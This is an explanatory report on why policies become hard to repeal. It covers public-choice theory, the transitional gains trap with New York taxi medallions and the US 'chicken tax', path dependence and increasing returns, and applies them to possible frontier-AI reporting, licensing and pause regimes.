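# Why policies become hard to repeal: public choice, path dependence and the case of frontier-AI rules

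## What does it mean for a policy to be locked in?

Policies often stay in force after the reasons for them have weakened or disappeared. Economists and political scientists have studied why for decades and still disagree. A well-known case is the American duty on imported light trucks, which began with a trade dispute over chicken. In the early 1960s the European Economic Community, a forerunner of the European Union, set a common tariff on imported poultry. Chang (2023), in *Chickens, Trucks, and Tariffs*, a short history for the Law Library of Congress, mentions accounts that put the American loss at $26 million of trade with West Germany alone. Talks failed, and President Johnson (1963), in *Proclamation 3564*, responded by raising duties on potato starch, dextrin, expensive brandy and trucks. From January 1964 the duty on an imported truck worth $1,000 or more would be 25 per cent of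 its value. International trade rules required the United States to withdraw the old rates from its trading partners in general, so a measure aimed at Europe also covered trucks from elsewhere.

The duties on starch, dextrin and brandy have gone, but the truck duty was still in force in 2023, when Chang noted that it no longer had any connection with poultry, although people still called it the "chicken tax". Ikenson (2003), a critic of the duty writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, had already described it as "a policy in search of a rationale". Its status since 2023 is less clear. According to Mondaq's *Trump Tariff Tracker* (2026), American tariffs on European cars and trucks were due to rise to 25 per cent in July 2026 if the European Union did not adopt a new trade deal, in a dispute unrelated to poultry.

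All four duties started on the same day, for the same reason and under the same signature, so neither age nor origin can explain why one outlasted the others.

### Persistence, neglect and lock-in

Persistence means that a policy is still in force after a given time, whatever the cause. Policies often persist because people still want them. A speed limit outside a school may last fifty years because each new set of parents would ask for it if it were missing.

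Legislatures have little time and ministers have even less, so a rule can also survive for decades because nobody with the power to remove it thinks about it. Such a rule may look locked in but be repealed quickly once somebody notices it.

A policy is locked in when it stays in place because abandoning it has become too burdensome or is politically blocked, even if the country would choose something else starting from scratch. People may know the rule is bad but try to repeal it and fail, or decide that trying is not worth the effort.

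Neglect and lock-in are easy to confuse from outside, as the truck duty shows. Ikenson wrote in 2003 that "nobody quite knows why" it remained, which sounds like neglect. In remarks carried by ABC 17 News, he gave a more political explanation: the Americans who gained from the other three duties had far less clout than the car industry. If he is right, the duty had defenders all along, and the only puzzle is why they seldom had to speak up for it.

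A policy's age alone doesn't show whether it is locked in, because most public policies last a long time, as Pierson (2000) observes in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*. Pierson also warns against assuming that an old institution must be useful because it has survived. Its original advantage may have disappeared long ago. A new rule can also be locked in, and two years may be enough if firms have rebuilt their factories around it.

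### The counterfactual test

A better test is whether a government would choose the policy again if it were absent today. Coate and Morris (1995) argue in *Policy Persistence* that the usual explanation for why policies last, that their beneficiaries organise to defend them, is seriously incomplete. If farmers are strong enough to protect a subsidy, they are presumably strong enough to win one from scratch, so the subsidy would exist today whether or not an earlier government had introduced it. To show that a policy persists because it was adopted in the past, one has to explain how its adoption changed the political contest over it.

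Their explanation is that people invest money to take advantage of a policy, and will then pay more to keep it than they would have paid to get it. The model has a single firm, which can work in an ordinary sector or in one that the policy favours. Moving between them costs *s*. With the policy in place, the firm earns *G* more in the favoured sector than in the ordinary one. The policy costs the public more than the firm gains, and *D* is that net loss, excluding the cost of moving. A politician will enact the policy in return for a large enough contribution, and will sacrifice γ units of the country's wealth for one unit of personal gain.

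To illustrate the result with invented figures, let *G* be 4, *s* be 2, *D* be 6 and γ be 2.

| | Firm starts in the ordinary sector | Firm already in the favoured sector |
|---|---|---|
| Most the firm would pay for the policy | *G* − *s* = 2 | *G* + *s* = 6 |
| Least the politician would accept | (*D* + *s*)/γ = 4 | (*D* − *s*)/γ = 2 |
| Result | No policy | Policy |

A firm in the ordinary sector must pay to move before it can benefit from the policy, so the policy is worth less to it. A firm already in the favoured sector has paid to move, and would have to pay again to leave if the policy ended. The politician's price also falls once the firm has moved, because ending the policy would waste resources on moving it back. The same firm and politician therefore keep a policy that they would never have introduced. If moving costs nothing, the two columns become identical and the policy's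 history no longer matters.

The model depends heavily on the assumption, which Coate and Morris acknowledge, that only the firm can lobby. Each citizen loses too little to bother organising. If citizens could bid against the firm, they would outbid it whenever the policy made the country poorer, and the policy would end. This kind of lock-in requires both an investment by the firm and citizens who don't lobby.

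A policy can also pass the test for lock-in without investment or lobbying. Coate and Morris cite a model by the economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik in which a majority rejects a reform and keeps the old policy because voters cannot tell in advance who will gain from the change, although the same majority would support the reform once it was in place.

In the test, "absent" has to mean that a country in today's circumstances never had the rule. Suppose instead that Washington abolished the truck duty tonight and debated it afresh tomorrow. The manufacturers and their lobbyists would still be there, with every plant they had built behind the tariff, and they might well win the duty back, as the firm in the right-hand column of the example above does. If we removed the rule but left its consequences in place, we would mistake lock-in for genuine demand. Nobody can observe the same country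 without that history, so the evidence has to come from places that resemble the adopter and happened to choose otherwise.

If that country would adopt the rule, the rule persists because people want it. If it would not, the rule persists through either neglect or lock-in, and the difference shows when somebody seriously tries to repeal it.

### Two schools and their starting questions

Public choice is the study of politics with the tools of economics. Its practitioners treat voters, lobbies, officials and politicians as people pursuing their own interests, and they ask who gains from an old rule. The gain is usually a rent, meaning income above what a competitive market would pay. For the truck duty, the obvious candidates are General Motors, Ford and Chrysler. ABC 17 News quotes a preliminary analysis by Jonathan Smoke, chief economist at the market-research firm Cox Automotive, in which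 prices of American-built trucks rose 5 to 6 per cent a year while car prices rose 2 per cent. That is consistent with a rent but proves little by itself, since trucks and their buyers may have changed over the same years for other reasons. Public-choice writers add that the price of an asset such as a licence can come to include the rent, so that later owners need the rule just to break even.

Historical institutionalism, which took shape in American political science during the 1980s, explains present institutions by the order and timing of past events. Historical institutionalists studying an old rule first ask what people have built around it. Pierson describes how individuals and organisations respond to a policy by acquiring specialised skills, forming relationships and even taking on political identities that make sense only while the policy lasts. People can do this without being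 greedy or even organised. In the case of the truck duty, a historical institutionalist would look at model ranges, suppliers and dealers, and at what would have to be redone in each if the duty were removed.

Public choice and path dependence overlap more than their vocabularies suggest. Coate and Morris model a bribable politician and a firm that lobbies for profit, but their result depends on adaptation to an existing policy, which is Pierson's subject. The two schools disagree about which process matters more in a given case.

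### Path dependence, broad and narrow

Historical institutionalists often say that a policy is path dependent, and the phrase has two meanings. Pierson takes the broad one from the historian William Sewell, for whom it means that earlier events affect the possible outcomes of later ones. In an example from the sociologist Andrew Abbott, a group that has organised 40 per cent of its potential members is in a very different position if it once had all of them than if it once had 10 per cent. The group's history matters, but nothing in the example prevents its membership from changing. The broad sense even covers cases where an early step provokes a reaction that sends events in the opposite direction.

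The narrow meaning comes from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who writes that once a country has started down a track, "the costs of reversal are very high". She prefers to compare the process to climbing a tree rather than following a path. A climber can turn back or move to another branch, and must if her own branch dies, but she tends to follow the one she started on. Pierson explains that each step along a course makes the next step in the same direction more attractive relative to the alternatives, so changing course gets harder over time. Economists call this increasing returns, and Pierson traces it to the cost of setting up a new arrangement, learning, the benefits of doing what others do, and expectations that a rule will last.

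The cost that keeps people from switching is the new investment they would have to make before an alternative gave them a better return. Money already spent is gone whether a country keeps a rule or drops it, so it is no reason to keep the rule. Pierson avoids the term "sunk costs" because it blurs this distinction.

The truck duty is path dependent in the broad sense almost by definition, since there would have been no proclamation without the poultry dispute. It is path dependent in the narrow sense only if it became harder to remove over time, which would have to be shown. Pierson adopts the narrow sense because the broad one had come to cover nearly everything, and this report uses only the narrow sense from here on.

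### Veto points

Both schools accept that veto points make policies hard to repeal, largely regardless of what the policy is. A veto point is a stage at which some person or body can stop a proposal, such as a committee, a second chamber, a president's signature or a referendum. In 1992, the political scientist Ellen Immergut compared health-care reform in Switzerland, France and Sweden. She argued that Swiss doctors were better able to defeat reforms they disliked because federalism and direct democracy gave them more places to do it. Veto points favour existing policies because only changing a policy requires agreement, a point that Coate and Morris draw from work by the economists Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen on delayed reforms.

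Some lock-in is deliberate. Politicians know that their rivals may soon hold office. Pierson, following the political scientist Terry Moe, describes how they design agencies that the next government will struggle to control, even if this means losing control themselves. Politicians may also want to limit their own power. A monarch who gives parliament power over taxation can no longer seize his subjects' wealth at will, and the economy grows faster because they trust that he can't.

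Veto points make a policy hard to reverse from the first day and, unless the constitution changes, equally hard to reverse thirty years later. That fits Levi's wording, since reversal is difficult, but not Pierson's mechanism, since the difficulty does not grow. Veto points also obstruct enactment as much as repeal. A theory of lock-in has to explain why one rule gets harder to remove while another, passed by the same legislature, does not.

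The truck duty had almost no formal veto points protecting it. Johnson's proclamation was to last until a president proclaimed otherwise, so on paper one signature could end it. Presidential orders generally don't last as long as statutes, and the usual explanation is that they are easier to cancel. *Persistent Unilateral Action*, a political science paper, points to a possible selection effect as well. Presidents act alone when the groups behind a policy are too weak to get it through the legislature, and weak groups are also poor at defending what they have won. An order can still outlast a change of president if it strengthens its supporters in the meantime. The paper's example is the Obama Justice Department's lax approach to cannabis, which continued under the Trump administration.

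A legislature can also reverse the default, so that a policy expires unless someone asks to keep it. Mondaq describes the four-year review of two sets of American tariffs on Chinese goods, dating from 2018. The trade representative notifies the domestic industries that benefit, and the tariffs expire if none of them asks for them to continue. This works well for clearing out neglected rules but does much less about defended ones, because the government notifies the people with the most reason to object.

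### Four forms of frontier-AI regime

The same questions arise for rules on frontier models, the most capable AI models. A frontier-AI regime is a set of binding duties on the companies that develop these models, and it could take four main forms.

Reporting duties are the lightest of these rules. A developer must tell a public authority which large models it is training, what its safety tests found and what has gone wrong, but it doesn't need permission and can keep working while officials read the reports. Under mandatory audits, an outside examiner checks the developer's claims, and the findings have legal consequences. Audits therefore require qualified examiners and a standard to check against.

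A licensing regime goes further by requiring developers to get permission before they train or release a model. To decide who needs a licence, the law can set a computing threshold, so that the requirement applies when training uses more than a certain number of arithmetic operations. The threshold is a proxy for what the model can do, which is lawmakers' real concern. If developers learn to get the same ability from less computation, models that the law was meant to cover will fall below the threshold. Political scientists call this drift, and it means that a licensing rule could remain in force, unamended, but no longer serve its purpose.

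The strictest form is a pause on training, which forbids developers to train models beyond some level, either for a fixed period or until a condition is met. A fixed-period pause lapses unless somebody renews it, but with a conditional pause, whoever decides whether the condition has been met becomes a veto point.

Whether a government could lift such rules matters because it would have to write them before it knew how large the danger was or where it lay. If the risk turned out to be small, or to depend on something other than the size of a training run, a locked-in licence would go on restricting developers and raising prices for the wrong reason, much as the truck duty did. But rules that are easy to lift have a drawback too. Developers would push hardest against a pause when a more capable model was within reach, which is also when the pause would matter most, and rivals would have little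 reason to believe in a pause that the government could drop within a week. As with Pierson's monarch, the commitment has value because it is hard to undo. Lawmakers would therefore need to decide which duties should be hard to repeal, and that choice depends on what would make them hard to repeal.

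## How do public-choice theories explain rules that outlive their purpose?

Public-choice writers explain why a rule outlives its purpose by looking for the people who would lose from its repeal. Even if these people are few and gain far less from the rule than it costs everyone else, they know what they stand to lose and they defend it. The argument goes back to *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) by the American economist Mancur Olson.

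### Why small groups organise

If a group wins a favourable law, every member benefits, including those who did nothing to help. Each member therefore has a reason to leave the work to the others, a practice economists call free riding. Olson argued that free riding harms large groups far more than small ones.

Suppose a rule raises prices so that ten million households lose $10 a year each, while four firms gain $20 million a year each. The country is $20 million a year worse off. A campaign for or against the rule costs $5 million. Any one of the firms could pay for the campaign and still come out ahead. The households could match it for 50 cents each, but no household gains by contributing, because its 50 cents won't decide the outcome and it will enjoy the lower prices anyway if the others pay. Most people wouldn't take the time to learn that the rule exists.

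Large groups do sometimes organise. Olson argued that they do so by offering members benefits that outsiders can't get, such as cheap insurance, or by making membership compulsory, as some trade unions do. He saw their lobbying as a by-product of organising for these other reasons.

### Regulation as a purchase

A 2021 retrospective in ProMarket traces one of the best-known papers on regulation, George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), to Olson's point about compact groups. Stigler, a Chicago economist, treated regulation as something that industries buy. The state can compel people, which no firm can lawfully do, and politicians can use that power to benefit an industry in return for the votes and money they need.

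Voters rarely stop politicians from granting industries the policies they want. They vote infrequently, and for representatives who decide many issues, so almost nobody has a reason to study any one policy. A congressman who refuses ten rich industries will face opposition from all ten at the next election. The people who would have lost from those ten policies won't rally to support him, because hardly anyone chooses a congressman for his combined views on airport subsidies, oil quotas and navy shipyards.

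Stigler also explained why industries ask for rules when they could ask for money. American limits on oil imports cost the public $5 billion or more a year, and he estimated that $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much. But a cash subsidy attracts new refiners, who claim a share, whereas a limit on entry keeps the benefit with the firms that won it. He expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over entry. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal airline regulator, which had not approved any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

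Stigler's evidence was suggestive but thin. In the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, Stigler found stricter limits where rail hauls were short and where farmers owned few trucks. Together with road quality, these factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits on four-wheeled trucks and a quarter for six-wheeled ones. His study of occupational licensing gave his theory less support, since more than half of his estimates within occupations were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Veterinarians did fit the theory, because states with a lot of livestock introduced licensing later,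 and livestock farmers are customers who are easy to identify and have reason to resist it.

Readers have come to associate Stigler's paper with "regulatory capture", but Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase in it. A critique that ProMarket published fifty years after the paper lists as the first weakness that Stigler "overclaims", citing his statement that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry".

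Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, had already produced a milder version in 1976. The politician in his model wants support from consumers as well as producers, so he raises the price only until a further rise would lose him as much support from consumers as it gained him from producers. The regulated price ends up between the competitive and monopoly levels. If costs or demand change, he can adjust the price without changing the rule, so a rule can survive a large change in circumstances.

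None of this yet answers Coate and Morris's objection that an industry able to keep a rule could also get it adopted again from scratch. The objection fails only if adopting the rule gives it more defenders, or more determined ones.

### Officials with a stake

The agency that enforces a rule can become one of its defenders. The economist William Niskanen argued in 1971 that heads of agencies want larger budgets, because their pay, staff and standing tend to grow with the budget. They also know better than the legislature what their work costs. Officials whose jobs depend on a rule can lobby to keep it, though they had no such jobs to defend before it existed.

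Gordon Tullock, a founder of public choice, saw a similar interest influencing policy in Alaska in *Transitional Gains and Transfers* (1986). He thought the state would have done better to give its oil money to residents, but the specialists who advised on such questions favoured government projects. Alaska ended up with more civil servants on better pay, and because the state could hardly dismiss them, he expected their gains to last as long as a generation.

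Officials who have paid for their posts have the most to lose from reform. Munger (2018), in *Tullock and the welfare costs of corruption*, quotes an Indian newspaper report that a job as a junior engineer in a development authority costs a bribe of 10 million rupees. The engineer expects to recover the money from people who need his signature. By the time a reformer arrives, the engineer may be earning no more than a normal return on what he paid, and the reform would wipe out his investment.

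In other cases, officials' motives are harder to identify. The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued against Niskanen that senior officials gain little from a bigger budget and often prefer a small office close to the minister. Some officials even argue against their own agencies. Alfred Kahn, who chaired the Civil Aeronautics Board in the late 1970s, pressed for airline deregulation, and the board closed in 1985.

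### Rules that burden a few rich firms

In most of these examples a few people gain and many lose, but plenty of regulation has the opposite pattern. Car-safety standards and limits on factory smoke cost a few rich firms a lot and help almost everybody a little. On Olson's reasoning, the firms should block such laws or get them repealed once the public loses interest. A frontier-AI regime would probably start in this position, with a handful of developers bearing most of the cost, so public-choice writers need to explain how such laws pass and survive.

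The American political scientist James Q. Wilson offered one explanation in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). He sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many, and described a different kind of politics for each combination.

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight, as railways and farmers did over truck weights | Entrepreneurial politics: somebody rouses the public against an organised opponent, as with car safety |
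| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics: the winners meet little resistance, as with oil import quotas | Majoritarian politics: leaders appeal to broad opinion, as with public pensions |

The safety and pollution laws belong in the top right-hand cell. Wilson argues that they pass when a skilled campaigner dramatises the problem, often helped by a scandal, and puts the industry on the defensive. The lawyer Ralph Nader did this for car safety. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, its president had to apologise to a Senate subcommittee in March 1966, and Congress passed a vehicle-safety law later that year. In Wilson's account, campaigners, journalists and officials act partly on their beliefs about what is right, a motive that Stigler's theory leaves out.

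Wilson gives a better explanation of how such a law passes than of why it lasts. After it passes, scandals fade and campaigners take up other causes, while the firms go on paying the costs and employing lobbyists.

Stigler conceded that some rules hurt the industries they regulate, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but he called these rules exceptional and said his theory explained them too. Often the reason is that another organised group gains. Limits on truck weights, for example, burdened truckers and helped the railways. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle named this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after the Baptists who campaign to close liquor shops on Sundays and the bootleggers who profit when the shops close. But almost any rule helps somebody, so a search for winners afterwards will nearly always find one. The explanation is convincing only if the winners lobbied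 for the rule, or if their interests predict where it will be strict, as the railways' interests did in Stigler's study.

The other reply is that a rule can burden a whole industry and still help its largest members. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman accepts that some regulation does good on balance but stresses that it can still reduce competition. Large, established drug companies can far more easily afford to prove to the American drug regulator that a medicine works than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010, imposed costs that led many smaller banks to leave the business.

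Suppose, for illustration, that complying with a rule costs every firm $20 million a year, whatever its size. That is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, and 20 per cent for one with sales of $100 million. If the rule drives out small rivals that would have reduced the large company's profits by more than $20 million a year, the large company should want to keep it, even if it opposed the rule at first. This holds only if the threat comes from small rivals, because equally rich competitors can also afford to comply.

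### The transitional gains trap

The best-known public-choice explanation for rules that outlive their purpose is Tullock's *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975), which applies even to rules that no longer make anybody rich. Tullock began by observing that many government programmes seem designed to help a particular industry, yet the people in it do no better than people elsewhere and would still suffer heavily if the programme ended.

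Tullock's solution depends on the price of entering the industry. If a licence brings its holder $10,000 a year in rent, an investor who can earn 5 per cent elsewhere will pay up to $200,000 for it, because that sum would earn him the same $10,000 a year. The first holder, who got the licence free, can sell it and keep the $200,000. A buyer who pays that price is no richer than if he had invested elsewhere, but he loses the full $200,000 if the government abolishes the licence. *Is Tullock Correct about Sunday Closing Laws?* (Moorhouse, 1984) quotes Tullock's statement that later holders "usually will be injured by cancellation of the original gift".

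The calculation assumes that buyers expect the licence to last for ever. Suppose instead that they see a 5 per cent chance each year that the government will abolish it. After a year, the buyer will have collected $10,000 and will have a 95 per cent chance of still owning a licence worth the same price, *P*. To give him a 5 per cent return on average, the price must satisfy

1.05 *P* = 10,000 + 0.95 *P*,

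so *P* is $100,000. In general the price is the yearly rent divided by the sum of the discount rate and the yearly chance of repeal.

How much wealth a repeal would destroy therefore depends partly on how long people expect the rule to last. If a new government persuades everybody that the licence is safe, its price doubles from $100,000 to $200,000 without any change in the law. The current holder gains $100,000, and repeal would then destroy $200,000. A buyer who expected repeal has a weaker claim to sympathy if it comes, because the risk halved the price he paid and he earned 10 per cent a year while the licence lasted.

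Robert Higgs gives a farming example in the Independent Institute's *Gordon Tullock and the Transitional Gains Trap*. In the 1930s, American lemon growers won the right to jointly limit how many lemons reached the market. Lemon land became more valuable, and its owners at the time kept the gain. The Depression that justified the cartel is long over, but anyone who bought the land later paid more for it because of the cartel and would lose heavily if the cartel ended.

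Ordinary households can be caught in the same way. Richard McKenzie, an economist who wrote a textbook with Tullock, applied the argument in 2017 to the American tax deduction for mortgage interest. Buyers bid up house prices because of the deduction, so later owners paid for it in advance, and they objected at once when Republicans in Congress proposed to cap it at the first $500,000 of a loan. The law passed that year capped it at $750,000 and left existing mortgages under the old, higher limit. This protected current owners from a larger tax bill, but not from any fall in the price of their houses.

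A reader commenting on a biography of Tullock at Econlib (2018) raised the good objection that someone who bought a cornfield has no more reason to fight for an ethanol mandate than the original owner would have. The purchase price is gone either way, and each of them would lose the same amount if the mandate ended.

An owner should pay up to $200,000 to win the licence and the same amount to keep it, so the money alone explains why the rule exists but not why it is hard to repeal. Tullock's trap also needs people to treat a loss differently from an equal gain that they never had. McKenzie appeals to the endowment effect, the tendency to value what we already own above what we would pay to get it. The public may also react differently to losses, because people feel extra sympathy once they know exactly who will lose, which Anne Krueger called "identity bias". Abolishing a licence may bankrupt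 a driver who borrowed to buy it, while refusing to grant a windfall disappoints somebody who never had it. By the time of repeal, the original winners have sold up, and nobody can easily take the gain back from them.

### New York's taxi medallions

Tullock's main illustration was the taxi medallion, according to the Independent Institute's *Freedom, Fairness, and the Transitional Gains Trap*. A New York medallion is a metal plate that allows a yellow cab to pick up passengers who hail it in the street, and the city has limited the number since 1937. Eagle's *The Perils of Regulatory Property in Land Use Regulation* (2014) recounts that such schemes began as an attempt to secure decent wages for drivers and safer roads. A New York medallion cost about $25,000 in 1962.

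In *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, the economist John Kay (2004) wrote that he thought the city could no longer remove the limit, because deregulation would wipe out the savings of owner-drivers. A gradual end would hardly help, he added, because nobody wants to buy an asset that is certain to lose value. Likewise, in the example above, if the government announced that the $200,000 licence would lapse in ten years, the remaining rent would be worth about $77,000, and the holder would lose about $123,000 on the day of the announcement.

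The price of a New York taxi medallion rose from $200,000 in 2002 to more than $1 million in 2014, according to Brian Rosenthal's investigation for the *New York Times*. Changing beliefs about repeal can't plausibly explain the whole rise. If the yearly rent and a 5 per cent discount rate had stayed the same, a fivefold rise would mean that buyers in 2002 saw a 20 per cent chance of repeal each year and buyers in 2014 saw none. Rosenthal found that lending had loosened, with banks and private lenders making risky loans, and that industry leaders had deliberately overpaid to push prices up. Some of the price was capitalised rent and some was a bubble, so the price overstated what the rule was worth.

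City officials encouraged people to think taxi medallions were a safe investment. Documented's *NYC Yellow Taxi Medallion Crisis, Explained* (2021) quotes a buyer who remembers Mayor Michael Bloomberg promising that the city "would guarantee our investment". In 2011 Gary Roth, an analyst at the city's taxi commission, warned in an internal memo of a possible crisis. A pamphlet for a 2014 city auction nevertheless showed a graph of medallion prices under the heading "It's Better than the Stock Market", according to iNFOnews' *Panel says ‘mission-driven’ investors should help cabbies*. The city made $855 million from medallion sales between 2002 and 2014.

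Tullock regarded the creation of transitional gains as a mistake. *Transitional gains and rent extraction* (Holcombe, 2019) suggests that politicians may create them on purpose, to collect rents for themselves. New York's sales fit that description, since a city that auctions a licence collects the capitalised rent in advance. But the sales are also consistent with officials having believed what their own pamphlet said.

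Uber and its rivals could enter the market without a change to the medallion rule because city law reserved only street hails for yellow cabs, and the newcomers' passengers booked by phone. In November 2014, WNYC's *Taxi Medallion Prices Drop 17%* reported the fall, though a taxi commission spokesperson called the findings "speculative". A city task force later put the average price at $1.25 million in 2012 and $188,000 in 2018, according to WEIS Radio. Chauffeur Driven's *Rising Medallions Could Be Good News for All NYC Transportation* puts the peak at $1.32 million in 2014 and the low at $79,106 in May 2021, a fall of 94 per cent. By October 2025 the price had recovered only slightly, to $115,000, according to AutoMarketplace's *NYC Taxi Medallion Prices Climb 24%* (2025).

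The owners had lost most of what repeal would have cost them, although the city had not repealed the medallion limit, which is still in force. In *TLC Unveils New, Celebratory Medallion to Mark the United States’ 250th Anniversary* (2026), the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission presented a new design for the plate on every active yellow cab. The limit is a case of drift. Kay was right that the city would not abolish medallions, but their survival on paper did little for the people who had paid for them. When the threat was repeal, the owners only needed the city to do nothing. To limit competition from Uber, they needed it to pass new restrictions, and the veto points that had made repeal difficult made those restrictions difficult to pass too.

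The drivers who bought medallions late bore much of the loss. Jacobs (2022), in *Distressed Drivers*, describes owners with very high debts "through no fault of their own", and in January 2020 the city's Taxicab Medallion Sale Prices Task Force (2020) declared the industry "in a state of crisis". The drivers were numerous and scattered, but each had a great deal at stake, and they had a union, the New York Taxi Workers Alliance. In October and November 2021 it held a two-week hunger strike outside City Hall and won a debt-relief programme (Brooklyn Eagle, 2025), but the medallions did not regain their old value.

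### Voters who cannot tell whether they would gain

Taxi medallion owners knew exactly what they would lose. In broader reforms, such as opening a country to foreign trade, many people don't know how they will fare. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) shows that this uncertainty alone can keep a bad policy in place, even when voters are rational and indifferent to risk.

Suppose 100 voters decide by majority whether to adopt a reform. Forty work in the industry that will benefit. The other 60 work in the industry that will shrink, and some of them will switch to the growing one and prosper.

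| Voters | Number | Each expects before the vote | Each gets after the reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already in the winning industry | 40 | +1 | +1 |
| In the shrinking industry, will gain | 20 | −⅓ | +1 |
| In the shrinking industry, will lose | 40 | −⅓ | −1 |

Suppose that 40 people in a country of 100 know a reform will gain them 1 each. The other 60 know that 20 of them will gain 1 and 40 will lose 1, but none knows which group he is in. Each of the 60 therefore expects to lose a third on average, (20 − 40)/60, and votes against the reform. It fails by 60 votes to 40, although it would have left 60 people better off and the country richer by 20. If a government imposes the reform anyway, people learn whether they gained or lost, and a vote to restore the old policy fails by 60 to 40.

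Voters can also make the opposite mistake, but it tends not to last. Suppose 10 of 100 voters are sure to gain from a reform. Of the other 90, 20 will gain 3 units each and 70 will lose two-thirds of a unit each, but nobody knows who will be in which group. Each of the 90 expects to gain about 0.15 units, so everybody votes for the reform. Afterwards, the 70 losers discover they are worse off and can repeal it. Voters who reject a reform don't find out who would have gained, so they will reject it again however often they are asked. Fernandez and Rodrik call this tilt towards existing policy a status quo bias.

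The uncertainty in their model arises because a worker has to invest in new skills before he finds out how well he would do in the other industry. A trial period may not solve this, because workers may not think it worth retraining for a reform that could end next year. Knowing this, they may vote against even the trial.

Fernandez and Rodrik's result also depends on their assumption that people who care a lot about the reform can't easily buy the support of those who care less. Otherwise the 40 certain winners, who stand to gain 40 between them, could win over the 60 doubters by paying them a little over 20 in total in advance. Promises to compensate the losers later are hard to believe, because the winning majority can vote to stop paying once the reform is in place. Munger finds the same problem central to Tullock's trap.

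Fernandez and Rodrik cite Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s as evidence. In each case, an authoritarian government opened the economy to trade against the wishes of business, which later became the policy's strongest defender. The cases fit the model, but they are the best-known successes of trade reform, so they can't show how often imposed reforms collapsed.

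A later comment in the *American Economic Review*, also called *Resistance to Reform* (2004), uses the same trade model to argue that reforms may last longer than Fernandez and Rodrik suggest. Once a reform is in place, people move into the activities it rewards and vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it at the outset had they known exactly how they would fare. By the same reasoning, a bad policy could also last if people had time to adapt their working lives to it before anyone tried to repeal it.

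## How do increasing returns make a policy harder to leave?

A policy can become harder to repeal even if nobody gets rich from it and nobody lobbies to keep it. Historical institutionalists explain this with increasing returns, the process behind path dependence in the narrow sense. They borrowed the idea from economists studying why one technology drives out another.

### An urn and a market

Pierson explains increasing returns with a thought experiment that mathematicians call a Polya urn. A very large urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the urn holds two red balls and one black, and the chance of drawing red again rises from a half to two thirds. After another red it is three quarters. Early draws change the odds a lot, but once the urn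 holds 1,000 balls, one more draw shifts the share of red by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The share of red therefore settles at a value that nobody can predict beforehand. After two draws the urn is equally likely to hold one, two or three red balls out of four, and a hundred repetitions of the experiment would probably end with a hundred different shares. An early run of red has a lasting effect because it makes every later red more likely, whereas an early run of heads in a long series of coin tosses hardly matters in the end because it doesn't affect later tosses.

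The share of red balls in an urn can settle at 60 per cent, whereas a country usually has one rule or the other. Pierson thinks most social processes are closer to one with only two possible end points. The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) modelled a market of this kind in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. Economists were slow to accept the paper, which took six years and 14 rewrites to reach an academic journal, according to IIASA, the research institute in Austria that issued the first version.

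In the model, users arrive one at a time in random order, choose technology A or B, and keep it. Each technology improves as people adopt it, so later users get a better version. Half the users naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Suppose a user who prefers A values A at 10 and B at 8, a user who prefers B values them the other way round, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value.

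At first each user chooses the technology they prefer, so the gap between the two goes up and down at random. Eventually one of them, say B, gets 21 users ahead by chance. B's extra users are then worth 2.1 to someone who prefers A, which outweighs their preference of 2 for A, so they choose B. Every later user also chooses B, which adds to its lead. At the start, A was just as likely to win. With these numbers, one technology shuts out the other after 441 users on average.

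Reversing the outcome gets more expensive with every new user. When B leads by 21, a subsidy of a little over 0.1 per user would win back the people who prefer A. A hundred users later B leads by 121, and the subsidy would have to exceed 10.1, more than A was worth to anybody at the start. Arthur concludes that small taxes and subsidies can't undo lock-in, and that a subsidy large enough to work would switch the whole market to the other option.

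None of this happens if returns diminish. Arthur gives the example of hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as engineers use up the best dam sites. In that version of his model, users move to whichever technology has fallen behind, and the two share the market predictably. Regulation can also have diminishing returns. If a rule sends every firm to the same few accredited laboratories, fees and waiting times may rise as the rule spreads, and firms may like it less each year.

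### Four sources of increasing returns

Pierson draws on Arthur's later work for four features that produce increasing returns. The regulatory examples that follow mostly illustrate how each feature could work, and neither man studied them, except those credited to them.

Large set-up costs give people a reason to pick one option and stay with it, because each further use lowers the average cost. Suppose a government requires a crash test for every new car model, and a manufacturer spends $50 million on a test centre. That is $50 million per model if the firm tests one model, but $1 million per model if it tests fifty. A rule based on computer simulation might be cheaper for a firm that had not built a test centre, but this firm would have to pay for the simulations while its centre stood idle.

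Learning effects make a rule easier to live with as people gain skill in applying it. A drug company that has filed twenty applications knows which data the regulator's reviewers will ask for, and the reviewers know how to read its files. Experience improves machines too. Arthur mentions that supersonic aircraft improved rapidly once engineers had experience with real designs in flight.

Coordination effects arise when a rule is worth more to each person because others follow it. *Path Dependence*, an online encyclopedia entry, gives the example of track gauge, the distance between the rails. A gauge is more valuable to a railway the more of its connecting railways use it. Drivers care even less than railways do which side they use, as long as everyone uses the same one, and Arthur points out that modest rewards to individual drivers would probably not get them to switch.

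A government can make everyone switch at once, though. Sweden did this in September 1967, when it moved from driving on the left to driving on the right, twelve years after voters had rejected the change in a referendum. Pierson mentions Britain's official shift to metric measures as a similar case. He considers it modest because switching cost little and the main problem was getting people to do it at the same time.

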